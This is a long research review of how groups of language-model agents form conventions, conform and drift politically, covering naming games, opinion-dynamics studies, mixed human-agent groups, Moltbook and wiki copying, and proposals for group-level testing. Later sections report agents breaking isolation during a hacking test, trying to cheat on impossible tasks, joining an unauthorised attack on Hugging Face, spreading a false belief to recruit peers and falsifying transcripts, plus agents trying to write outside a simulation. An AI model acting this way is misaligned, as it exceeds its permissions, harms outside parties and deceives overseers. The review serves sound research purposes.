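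Model size predicts influence less reliably when agents give reasons. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven open-weight models classify texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. They then showed each model an opposing answer with an explanation and measured how far its answer shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones from the same family. In pairs of different-sized Gemma or Llama models, the smaller model was at least as influential as the larger one.

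The shift depended more on the model receiving the message than on the sender. Gemma 3 27B almost always gave the same answer when alone, yet it was the most easily swayed of the large models, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.89. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.28 on sarcasm, although it often gave different answers to the same text.

This fits the naming game. A label there looks the same whichever model produced it, so the stronger model's advantage must come from how its agents respond to what is in their memories, not from more persuasive speech. Laustsen and colleagues found that an agent's own record had a similar effect in one model. When they removed Qwen 2.5 72B's earlier answer from its prompt, the influence of Llama 3.3 70B on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Removing Llama's earlier answer from its prompt did not change its susceptibility to Qwen.

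The two studies' results still conflict on whether larger models resist influence better. Soffer and colleagues found that larger models were more resistant when seven peers all gave the same wrong answer. Models with at least 27 billion parameters switched to it in 7.1 per cent of trials, compared with 27.8 per cent for those with at most 4 billion. Replacing wrong answers with correct ones helped the large models from the first replacement on, while the small ones improved substantially only when the correct answers approached a majority. But the small group had only two models, and a larger model may resist a wrong answer simply because it can produce the right one on its own, which does not help it when the answers are meaningless labels.

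Some mixtures of models do not settle on a single label. Saab and Abdallah formed a group of ten agents from three sizes of Qwen2.5, and it reached lasting agreement in every run with memory unless the program paired only similar agents. When they replaced two of the smallest Qwen agents with copies of Yi-1.5-6B, no run reached lasting agreement, although groups made up entirely of Yi agents did. There were only three runs per condition, but a related group shows that agents rarely adopted labels from other models. Yi agents in that group saw a different label from another model about a thousand times under each pairing rule, and adopted it in at most 3 per cent of cases. The other models adopted Yi's label almost as rarely, and under most of the rules the group ended up divided eight to two. More links between the two camps would not have helped, because the agents already met often and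 still kept their own labels in nearly every case.

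## Experiments with factual questions, political opinions and human participants

Agents that solve problems together exchange reasons as well as answers, and their answers can be wrong, whereas agents in a naming game exchange only their choices of word, none of which is right or wrong. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that discussed either mathematics problems or political statements.

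Most groups had 32 agents, all running the same model. For mathematics, the agents chose between two possible answers to a competition problem, and each had seen the worked solution to a different problem, to represent its expertise. For politics, they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". Each agent represented a different person, with a profile based on a real survey respondent.

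A network determined which agents exchanged messages, and each link was either friendly or unfriendly. In each of eight rounds, an agent read its neighbours' latest messages, grouped by whether it tends to agree or disagree with the source. It then answered five times and wrote two sentences defending its majority answer. Agents had to give snap judgements, without reasoning, and did not see their earlier answers.

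### Conviction, accuracy and political drift

El and colleagues score each vote as +1 or −1 and take the average of an agent's five votes as its opinion. The average of all opinions is the group's net opinion, and the average of the squared opinions is its conviction. If every agent splits its votes three to two, conviction is only 0.04. If half the agents always vote one way and half the other, the net opinion is 0 but conviction is 1.

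The researchers use "indifference" for low conviction, "polarisation" for high conviction with a net opinion near zero, and "consensus" for high conviction with a strong net opinion. Conviction rose during the discussion for every model and both kinds of question. Indifference became rarer and consensus became more common.

The names of these regimes can be misleading, because the researchers set the cut-offs separately for each model and kind of question so that each regime covered about a third of the observations. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, a group counts as indifferent even if nine agents in ten vote the same way all five times and the rest do so four times out of five. A group can count as reaching consensus with only 69 per cent of votes on one side. The researchers also kept only questions on which a model's answers varied a lot, which partly explains why opinions started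 weak. The rise in conviction is therefore better evidence than the number of groups in each regime.

Discussion helped on mathematics questions. With all four models, more groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse, and the gains were largest for GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B and Qwen3.5 9B. Llama 3.1 8B groups also moved away from one of the two answer options, whose share fell from 39 to 16 per cent, although each option was correct equally often.

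On politics, groups of three of the four models moved to the right.

| Model | Groups with a right-leaning majority before discussion | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly lower |

These figures cover only twelve statements. Agreeing is the right-leaning answer for six and the left-leaning answer for the other six, so a general tendency to agree would cancel out. Each model discussed each statement in 40 groups. The shift for GPT-4o-mini amounts to about 34 groups, so a single statement could account for all of it. The shift for Gemma must come from at least three statements.

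### Predicting answers from social pressure

El and colleagues explain these changes with a model in which agents tend to move towards answers that put them under less social pressure. An agent is under pressure when it disagrees with friendly neighbours, agrees with unfriendly ones, or goes against its own leaning. With the weights combined into one for each kind of neighbour, the probability that agent i answers +1 in the next round is

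P = 1 / [1 + exp(−h_i)], where h_i = a F_i + b U_i + g_i.

F_i is the number of friendly neighbours that answered +1 minus the number that answered −1, and U_i is the same difference for unfriendly neighbours. The agent's own leaning, g_i, comes from its profile and the question. For example, if a = 1, b = 0 and g_i = 0, an agent with three friendly neighbours that gave one answer and one that gave the other has an 88 per cent probability of giving the same answer as the three. The curve has the same shape as the tanh rule for agents that see the whole group, but here each agent responds only to its neighbours.

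In six of the eight combinations of model and kind of question, b was positive, so agents moved towards the answers of unfriendly neighbours, with whom they supposedly tend to disagree, though less than towards those of friendly ones. Only GPT-4o-mini on political statements had a clearly negative b, which means that unfriendly neighbours pushed agents away. The attraction between unfriendly neighbours helps explain why groups moved towards consensus, since two camps are hard to keep apart if each also attracts the other.

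To test the model, El and colleagues fitted it on half the questions and predicted the answers to the rest. Agents seldom change their answer between rounds, so always predicting no change would usually be right. The researchers therefore gave equal weight to agents that switched and agents that stayed, and to each of the two answers. On this measure, predicting no change scores 50 per cent, while their model scored 75 to 86 per cent when predicting one round ahead.

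Predicting all eight rounds from the opening answers was harder. The model scored 61 to 77 per cent, compared with 53 to 65 per cent for repeating the opening answers. For Gemma and Llama on mathematics, with networks that were not used to fit the model, a rule that used only the group's average opinion did practically as well. Some of the error is unavoidable, because repeated runs with the same agents, network and question often ended differently. The approach also worked for a mixed group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it scored 80 to 82 per cent when predicting one round ahead.

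El and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to a stronger pull from neighbours with the right answer. When they fitted separate weights, friendly neighbours that were right counted for 11 to 17 per cent more than friendly neighbours that were wrong. Good arguments could have this effect, but so could something simpler. Suppose an agent has R friendly neighbours with the right answer and W with the wrong one, with weights a_R and a_W. Their combined push towards the right answer is

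a_R R − a_W W = ½(a_R + a_W)(R − W) + ½(a_R − a_W)(R + W).

The first term on the right describes ordinary majority-following. The second depends on how many friendly neighbours the agent has but not on what they answer, so it acts much like a fixed lean towards the right answer. The model might not capture such a lean in g_i, because it reduces each profile and each question to three numbers. The extra weight of correct neighbours is weak evidence that agents recognise good arguments, because the agents may already have leaned towards the right answer.

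### Why another study found a liberal drift

Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026), in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, found political drift mostly in the opposite direction. They had two copies of a model exchange 20 messages, with both instructed to hold the same strong view, either liberal or conservative, on one of eight US political topics. Two agents that agree have no reason to change their minds, so the researchers treated a message supporting the other side as a sign of bias.

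Coppolillo and colleagues tested nine models, with 50 conversations for each topic and side. Conservative pairs often produced liberal messages, while liberal pairs seldom produced conservative ones. Often only one of the two agents changed sides, so it could not have been conforming to its partner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play conservatives. The study was first posted in January 2025, so all nine models are from 2024 or earlier.

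A standard questionnaire had not detected most of this drift. When the researchers asked agents with the same assigned views to rate political statements, only Gemma 1.1 and GPT-3.5 showed a liberal lean. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the questionnaire score averages ten answers, while the conversation score takes only the largest departure in each conversation. If every message had a 5 per cent chance of supporting the other side, the average would barely change, yet 64 per cent of conversations would contain at least one such message.

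The program also rewrote an agent's instructions whenever its stance appeared to shift, so one stray message, or one error by the model that classified the messages, could become the agent's assigned view. Neither feature explains why the drift was mostly liberal, but the choice of classifier may partly explain it. In conversations on climate change between agents running Mixtral, Llama 3 70B detected drift in 92 per cent of conservative pairs and in no liberal pairs. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the classifier, the figures were 93 and 30 per cent.

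The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the direction of drift.

| | El and colleagues | Coppolillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 32 agents with varied profiles | 2 agents with the same assigned view |
| Response | "Agree" or "disagree" | A message that another model classifies |
| Drift | The majority changes sides | A message supports the other side |
| Models | GPT-4o-mini and three small open-weight models | Nine older models, none of them among the four |

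In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) had pairs of agents discuss twelve topics for five rounds. They separated the partner's influence from three biases: a pull towards the model's default stance on the topic, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, and a pull towards or away from the opinion voiced first. They detected the tendency to agree by also asking about the statement's negation.

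For most of the six models, the default stance had the largest effect. The partner's influence tended to exceed it only for GPT-4o and Grok. Llama's tendency to agree was about as strong as the effect of its default stance, while Qwen tended to disagree. The same conversation could therefore drift in different directions depending on the model and on how the experimenter worded the statement.

The default stance largely matched what a model answered without an assigned opinion. This may explain why Coppolillo and colleagues found so little with their questionnaire, since they questioned agents in character, just after the agents had received their instructions. Answers from models without assigned views might have predicted the drift better.

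If the older models lean liberal by default, as Coppolillo and colleagues say many language models do, the pull of the default stance would explain their result. The same pull would explain the rightward drift in the other experiment only if three of its models lean right on the twelve statements when they answer without reasoning. The published results don't establish this, so the opposite directions of the two results remain unexplained. An experiment could resolve the question by running the same models on the same statements in both set-ups and recording their answers without any persona.

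### How meaningless labels could divide a group

In the networks of El and colleagues, each link is fixed as friendly or unfriendly. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated agents whose trust in one another changes. These agents are simple learning rules, not language models. Each has a set of weights that turns an issue into a yes or a no, and a level of trust in every other agent.

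When one agent receives another's opinion, it trusts the sender more if they agree and less if they disagree. The receiver also moves its own opinion towards that of a sender it trusts and away from that of a sender it distrusts. If a trusted sender says something unexpected, the receiver mainly changes either its opinion or its trust, whichever it is less sure of.

The researchers then gave every agent one of two meaningless labels, A or B, and made some of the agents biased. A number h measures how strongly a receiver agrees with a message, and is negative if it disagrees. A biased receiver replaces h with h + b if the sender has the same label and with h − b if it has the other, where b is the size of the bias. With b = 0.5, a biased A agent that mildly agrees with a B agent (h = 0.3) reacts as if it disagreed (−0.2), and trusts the B agent less. If it mildly disagrees with another A agent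 (h = −0.3), it reacts as if it agreed (0.2), and trusts that agent more.

In simulations with 100 agents, the outcome depended on both the strength of the bias and the share of agents that had it.

| Bias | What the population does |
|---|---|
| Absent, very weak or very rare | Splits into two camps that distrust each other, unrelated to the labels |
| Favours the agent's own label, moderate and common | Splits into camps that match the labels in both trust and opinion |
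| Favours the agent's own label, strong, with many unbiased agents | Trust follows the labels but opinions do not |
| Favours the other label, common | Agents distrust their own label and trust the other, without forming consistent camps |

Testing agents one at a time could show how strongly biased they are, but not which of these states a mixed population would reach. Even without bias, these simulated populations polarise, whereas the groups in the study by El and colleagues mostly moved towards consensus. This is probably because the simulated agents move away from the opinions of those they distrust, while the language models usually moved towards the opinions of their unfriendly neighbours, though only weakly.

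Caticha and colleagues tested their learning rules against a language model. In one test, the model was given another analyst's conclusion and record of accuracy, and its opinion changed in the predicted direction in 94.7 per cent of 550 measurements. In a test of trust, the change was in the predicted direction in 86.0 per cent of 712 measurements. But moving away from an analyst who is usually wrong is sensible, because the record is evidence for the opposite conclusion, whereas the label "you tend to disagree with this source" provides no such evidence on its own. Neither test involved group labels or a population, so discrimination among language-model agents is so far only a prediction of the theory.

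### People and agents describing the same shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested what happens when some members of a group are people. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game about a tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each round, randomly paired players independently described the same figure, then saw each other's descriptions and a score for their similarity. Players did not know whether their partner was a person or an agent. The agents ran Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that accepts images.

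The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity in meaning between all final descriptions.

| Agents | People | Consensus | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 | 21 | about 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 | 12 | about 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 | about +4% |

In the group with three agents, the agents seemed to adapt to the people more than the people adapted to them, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the groups with more agents, people moved further towards the agents' initial descriptions than the agents moved towards the people's. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in consensus at intermediate shares of agents to people and agents favouring different descriptions. When agents made up three quarters of the group, consensus recovered, but around the agents' style of description. The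 group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the one with 18 used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

The agents had an advantage because their first descriptions were much more alike than the people's. They also changed their wording less from round to round. When the researchers repeated the game with eight agents running a smaller model, consensus was 0.725, compared with 0.534 for the larger model, because the smaller model's agents were less consistent and the people agreed among themselves more easily. Prompting the larger model's agents to keep to their own wording lowered consensus by a further 9.6 per cent. The effect therefore depends on how the agents behave as well as on how many there are.

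People's attitudes did not match their behaviour. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took for an AI, except for the six people in the group with 18 agents, who were more willing. Yet those six reported agreeing less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did.

These findings need replication. The comparison appears to rest on one group at each share, or 79 people in all, since the analysis counts only three agents in the 12.5 per cent condition. The statistical tests treat members as separate observations although they influenced one another for 40 rounds, so the tests can't measure how much two groups with the same mix would differ by chance. The recovery with 18 agents is also partly due to the fact that more than half of the pairs in that group consist of two agents, whose descriptions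 were similar before the game began.

### When interaction corrects errors

Interaction can correct errors when members make different mistakes and the reasons they exchange favour the right answer. If the members share a lean, they repeat it to one another and few argue against it. Giving copies of one model different personas does not remove the shared lean. The Gemma agents represented 32 different people, and almost all their groups still ended up with a right-leaning majority.

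The same pull can look like a correction on one question and a bias on another. Coppolillo and colleagues found a liberal drift on topics including climate change, where their example statement is that human activity is the main cause of global warming. An agent that starts by denying this and then drifts towards accepting it has moved towards the scientific evidence. Brockers and colleagues found that models' default stances lay close to the scientific consensus on questions that have one. There is no such standard for abortion or the distribution of wealth. Discussion does not always improve answers to factual questions either, since the small models in Dhayalkar's experiments often grew more confident in false claims whoever they talked to.

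A group's improvement on questions that a developer can check is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on questions with no checkable answer. In the experiments of El and colleagues, the three models whose groups improved most at mathematics were also the three whose groups' political opinions drifted to the right.

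## Observations of agents in open-ended and deployed systems

In a naming game, an agent has to propose a word for the same object in every interaction. Agents that run for days in a shared world or post on a public website can instead describe a thing without naming it, give it a name of their own or ignore it. Observing such agents can show whether shared names appear when nobody asks for any.

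### Names coined in towns, grid worlds and on a social network

*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) tracked names that agents coined in 2,557,395 messages. The messages came from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds (simulated maps divided into squares) and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each town had only ten agents, so most of the 44,845 were probably on Moltbook. For each new name, the researchers could see who coined it, who later used it and who had been exposed to it.

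In every setting, agents coined many names, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption peaked near the coiner, so most names had little chance of spreading far. The names that spread across a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals, which many agents needed to mention. A name is less useful for something an agent mentions only once or twice, because the agent can easily describe it instead.

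In the towns and on Moltbook, agents also adopted shorter names more often than longer ones. None of these associations establishes a cause. Agents close to the one that coined a name may be working on the same project and need a name for the same thing, and the things that agents mention most may have the shortest names.

Agents could build tools and propose them to their town (Baronchelli, 2026, *Neuralese in plain English*). Once the town had voted to register a tool, any agent could call it by name. Agents built 50 such tools, and 29 of them each had at least eight users among their town's ten agents. An agent that wanted a tool had to use its registered name, so these names did not have to compete as words in the naming game do. The number of users therefore mainly reflects how useful the tool was.

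A name can also acquire a more precise meaning than its words suggest. Agents in one town used "clean null" for a claim they had tested properly without finding an effect. One of them then built a grading tool with CLEAN_NULL as a result code. Anyone interpreting that result would have to know what the tool counted as a proper test.

After agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, they coined a burst of new names. This is weak evidence that such bursts are a warning sign, because it happened only once and agents starting any new project have new things to name. On Moltbook, about half of the names that agents widely adopted in the first two weeks appeared again in April or later, at least two months after the launch.

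Agents in a town could share names simply because every copy of a model would have picked the same word anyway. Price and colleagues tested this in follow-up experiments, where groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running Qwen called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although they had no information about colour. In 20 further groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time during the last 20 rounds, about the rate expected if eight of the ten agents shared a word. Agents from different groups used the same word only 16 per cent of the time.

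The objects had nothing to identify them, so the researchers matched objects across groups using the pairing that gave the most agreement. If all groups had used the same six words but attached them to different objects, this pairing would have made agreement between groups nearly as high as agreement within them. It was not that high, so the groups must have settled on largely different words, which a preference common to all copies cannot explain.

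### Emergence World

The best-known examples of expressions coined by agents come from experiments by Emergence AI, a company in New York. Its *Emergence World* describes a platform that lets agents run continuously for weeks in a shared environment. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the agents hold roles, accumulate memories, earn and spend an internal currency, vote and amend a constitution. The company followed eight populations of ten agents for days or weeks, and neither asked them to invent expressions nor rewarded them for doing so.

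Baronchelli's September 2026 essay describes two of these expressions. Agents in one world called independent reviewers "cold hands", and agents elsewhere wrote "the ledger remembers" to warn that an agent's past actions could later be held against it. One agent introduced such an expression, and others adopted it and soon used it without explanation. Agents also modeled new expressions on some of the existing ones.

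Agents used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times, which SmarterArticles compares to a stamp. With ten agents in the world, that averages more than 500 uses each. The total is little evidence of how many agents understood the phrase in the same way, because a model is likely to repeat a phrase that appears throughout its memory, whatever the phrase means.

Satya Nitta, co-founder and executive chair of Emergence, argues that overseers can observe agents without being able to understand them. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*. Some news reports made stronger claims, including Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026).

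Baronchelli welcomes the findings but rejects that reading. Nobody has shown that the agents invented a new language or deliberately hid what they were saying. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. Such jargon may not be a convention, because it may have no meaning for the agents to share. A reader's confusion is therefore poor evidence of a shared code. It would be better evidence if agents responded to an expression in the same way, for example by sending work to an independent reviewer whenever they were asked for "cold hands".

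Baronchelli also points out that Emergence ran each world only once. The study shows that such expressions can arise, but not how reliably they do. The eight towns in the study by Price and colleagues match the Emergence worlds in number and size, so they may well be the same towns rather than additional runs.

### Influence on Moltbook and Chirper.ai

A public network such as Moltbook has far more agents, but researchers can be less certain who is writing. People can post there only through AI assistants, though they can tell an assistant what to write. A phrase that thousands of accounts share may have come from their owners, a common template or other agents.

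Much of the activity on Moltbook isn't conversation either. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) examined 2.19 million posts by 175,036 agents over 61 days and found that 62.8 per cent of the posts carried out protocols for minting digital tokens. The protocols prescribe the form of these posts, so a count of repeated wording that included them would show near-perfect agreement even if the agents had not influenced each other.

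Moltbook agents also seem to respond to one another less than people do. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study by Li and colleagues in which agents posted heavily but showed "profound inertia". New word sequences kept appearing and old ones kept fading, so the site's vocabulary never became fixed. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit, the human discussion site on which it is modelled, and reports that Moltbook is less organised both in what agents discuss and in how they return one another's attention. These results are compatible with the adoption of names that Price and colleagues observed, because only a few names spread and they would barely affect an average over all the text.

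Agents in a community can also come to sound alike without any of them changing how they write. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes the distinct language of AI agent communities to attraction. For example, 1,000 agents might always write "shard" and another 1,000 always write "fragment". If 90 per cent of each group joins a community where its own word is common, each community will seem to have a convention, though no agent has influenced another.

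To separate attraction from influence, researchers need a record of how agents wrote before they met. They have one for Chirper.ai, another social network whose users are language models, covering about 32,000 agents over a year. Even with this record, two agents that become more alike after they meet may have changed because their owners edited their instructions or the site replaced the underlying model.

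### How agents on a wiki copied one another

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis and began leaving one another questions and answers there. Independent researchers later recovered the wikis' full history from the server logs. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses this history to compare what agents wrote with what they could have seen beforehand. Runs typically lasted two hours and the agents remembered nothing afterwards, so habits could pass from one batch of agents to the next only through the wiki pages. Similarly, agents in the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026) have limited lifespans but leave artefacts that outlast them.

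The main analysis covers 1,201 usernames, made up of 4,128 pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". Agents could call themselves anything, but they used only 256 different pieces. The chance that a newcomer used a piece was close to the share of names it could have seen that contained that piece. If six of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about one newcomer in five used it too.

De Marzo and colleagues find nothing to distinguish the popular pieces of names except that somebody used them first. That is doubtful for at least one piece, "OECD", which was common on 20 June. The OECD's statistics were a source of the test questions, so an agent with an OECD question had its own reason to put the word in its name, and such agents would have arrived in batches.

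Wording is a cleaner test. De Marzo and colleagues took 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question of a task. If ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on a page, the next agent writes A with probability

P = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ.

μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A after seeing only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B after seeing only A. These numbers, which the researchers call floors, measure the model's own habits. If both were zero, agents would write each form exactly in proportion to how often they see it. The slope in the table, measured on each agent's first use, is how fast the chance of writing a form rises with that form's share on the page.

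| Kind of pair | Example | Slope | Sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | R4 or #4 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | deadline or horizon | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Typographic habits | CONFIRMED or confirmed | 0.86 | 0.28 |

Agents had few prior habits for names that existed only on the wiki, so they were nearly always copying when they used one. Their use of capital letters was harder to change. Agents that had seen only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time.

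These slopes are comparable to the majority force β in the experiments where agents saw a list of everyone's opinions. In those experiments, β equals the slope, at an even split, of the probability of choosing the majority opinion against the majority's share. A lead grows by itself only if β is above 1, and all three slopes here are below 1. The wiki agents followed the majority without amplifying its lead, unlike the models that reached agreement in those experiments. The difference may come from the models or from the setting, since the wiki agents were writing notes about statistics rather than choosing sides in a group.

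This kind of copying made each page fairly consistent, but different pages used different forms, much as agents in clustered networks settled on different letters. In 348 cases, the majority form on the page differed from the majority form in the latest uses across the wiki, and agents followed the page 72 per cent of the time. The server logs contain only what agents wrote, so De Marzo and colleagues had to reconstruct what was visible and cannot tell what the agents actually read.

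### Working conventions on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the episode for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. While trying to cheat on the test, about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

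The agents soon developed ways of working together. They gave themselves distinctive names, often taken from their tasks. A request could name its recipient, its sender and the label under which to post the reply. Agents used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions that affected shared infrastructure, and used "owner" and STOP in similar ways. One agent coined RESETWATCH in a message about a reset of their environment, and another built a system of that name to log resets. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after they encountered impersonators.

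Wijk and colleagues call HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP "coordination norms". The word "norm" fits better here than in the letter game because an agent that ignores a HOLD may ruin another agent's work, which gives the other agent a reason to object. Agents did not always follow these norms, and coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

The board also had leaders. One agent, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that originated with that agent. A term could therefore spread because a coordinator used it in instructions to hundreds of agents, rather than through the pairwise exchanges of a naming game.

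Baronchelli argues that the conventions did not cause the attack but helped the agents organise once it was under way. The order of events supports the first part of this claim, since many agents had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. A convention such as the word HOLD also gave them no reason to attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers.

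The second half is plausible but harder to establish. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. This is evidence that communication was valuable, but agents without any shorthand might have done nearly as well with longer messages. Wijk and colleagues also find it difficult to tell how much coordination advanced the agents' goals and how much it distracted the agents.

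The shared term "poisoned" complicates the distinction between motive and organisation. Agents called themselves poisoned after seeing an answer they had obtained improperly, because they believed the test's scoring program would detect this and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others willing to risk their own tasks for the group, and told poisoned agents that they had nothing to lose. The label thus spread a false belief that made some agents readier to take risks. This belief helped supply willing participants for the research that led to the attack, though it did not start the attack itself.

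Conformity is another possible influence. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A strong tendency to follow the majority would produce this figure, but so would a common goal, a promising result that everyone could read, or assignments from a coordinator. The agents also ran on only a few different models, so many would have reacted alike even if each had seen the same information alone.

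The investigators had unusually good access, including raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs, but they spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale as far as the investigators could tell.

### Repeatability and tipping points

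Researchers cannot rerun the message board's history with one coordinator missing, and although they could rerun simulated worlds, they seldom do. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that studies of open-ended simulations commonly rely on a single run or a few pooled ones. It introduces repeatable worlds with saved agent states for statistical analysis. If such a world allowed a restart from a saved state, an experimenter could delete "the ledger remembers" from every agent's memory and see whether the agents behaved differently. GlossoGen, a platform presented in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), serves a similar purpose for research on how agent communication evolves.

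Until someone does this, the general pattern is better supported than any particular case. In towns, in grid worlds and on Moltbook, agents coined many names but shared few of them. "Cold hands" is known from a single run that Emergence recorded, and it might appear in only one run out of 20.

Tipping points are even harder to measure by observation, for the same reasons as in human societies. On the message board, agents that pressed for the same plan may have been committed to it, or they may have been following the evidence and open to changing their minds. It is also impossible to tell how much smaller the group could have been and still succeeded.

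Some populations may have no tipping point to find. Suppose that a share c of all writing on a long-lived wiki page comes from agents committed to form A, while the rest follow the copying rule. The share of A on the page then settles where

ρ = c + (1 − c) [μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ].

This equation has one solution for any c, whichever form the page started with. The table shows how often ordinary agents would write A when each sum of floors is split equally between the two forms.

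| Share of writing by committed agents | Coined names | Typographic habits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 67% | 56% |
| 10% | 75% | 60% |
| 20% | 83% | 67% |

Committed agents have a large effect on coined names when they make up ten per cent of the population, but the old form does not suddenly collapse at any particular share. If the committed agents stopped writing, the page would drift back towards an even split, because proportional copying does not sustain a majority.

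Most of the wiki's pages did not settle in this way because agents typically stopped editing a page within about an hour of its first edit. The order in which they wrote therefore mattered more than their numbers. If the first few notes on a page all say "#4", then under the rule the next agent has about a 95 per cent chance of writing "#4" too. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can set the convention for everyone who comes later, and needs no access to the models or their prompts to do so. On such a page, a single early writer could have the influence that requires a sizeable committed minority in the letter game.

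## Proposals for testing and protecting groups of agents

Researchers who study conventions want developers to test groups of models as well as single models, because single-model tests can miss what a group will do. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* concludes that a safety assessment also needs a map of which agents interact with each other. It cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 on the shift of AI agents from isolated tools to interacting populations. Hammond and colleagues made a similar case in 2025, listing failures that occur only when agents interact.

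Researchers disagree on whether such a test needs a group. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes several attacks on a live network and states that tests of isolated agents could not reproduce any of them. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) argue that measurements of a single agent can predict the group's behavior if the agent is measured in the same situation it will face in the group. The word game supports their view for simple choices, since tables extracted from single models reproduced what live groups did.

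### Predicting a group from one agent

The word-game studies already contain the parts of a practical test.

1. Measure how the model responds to its record. If the provider does not reveal the model's probabilities, a tester could sample 200 answers for each of the 1,365 memory states in the two-word game, or 273,000 in all, which gives each probability a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.
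2. Record how many agents the system will contain, which of them exchange messages, and how often.
3. Simulate that group many times from empty memories. Report how often each option wins and how often the group fails to agree.
4. Start the group on each option in turn, add committed agents and search for the critical mass. *Network topology* halves the range of possible shares at each step and runs 200 simulations per step. Seven steps locate the threshold to within one percentage point.
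5. Run a smaller live group to check the simulation.

Step 2 matters because the network can occasionally change which word wins, as it did for GPT-4o with "she" and "he".

### What such a test would miss

In the word game, an agent learns about one partner at a time. Many deployed agents see several contacts at once, and Baumann and Starnini found that such an agent's response depends on how many contacts it has. They told Mistral 7B, playing a social media user, how many of the accounts it followed supported a post, and asked whether it would share the post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, the model almost never did. When 20 of 100 had, the model shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

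Let f(j, k) be the probability that an agent with k contacts shares the post when asked after j of them have done so. The program asks again each time another contact shares, so by the time m contacts have shared, the agent has done so with probability

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

If f is 0.1 after the first contact and 0.4 after the second, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.46. Baumann and Starnini used these probabilities to predict, fairly accurately, how far posts would spread among 1,000 live agents and how many initial sharers that spread would require.

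They then tried a simpler version that averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts. On a network with hubs, it predicted that almost any number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade. In the live populations, 6 to 15 per cent of the agents had to share initially to set one off, depending on the post. On a sparse network, the simpler version failed to predict a large cascade that occurred. Because it can overestimate or underestimate cascades, a tester can't correct its predictions with a fixed factor.

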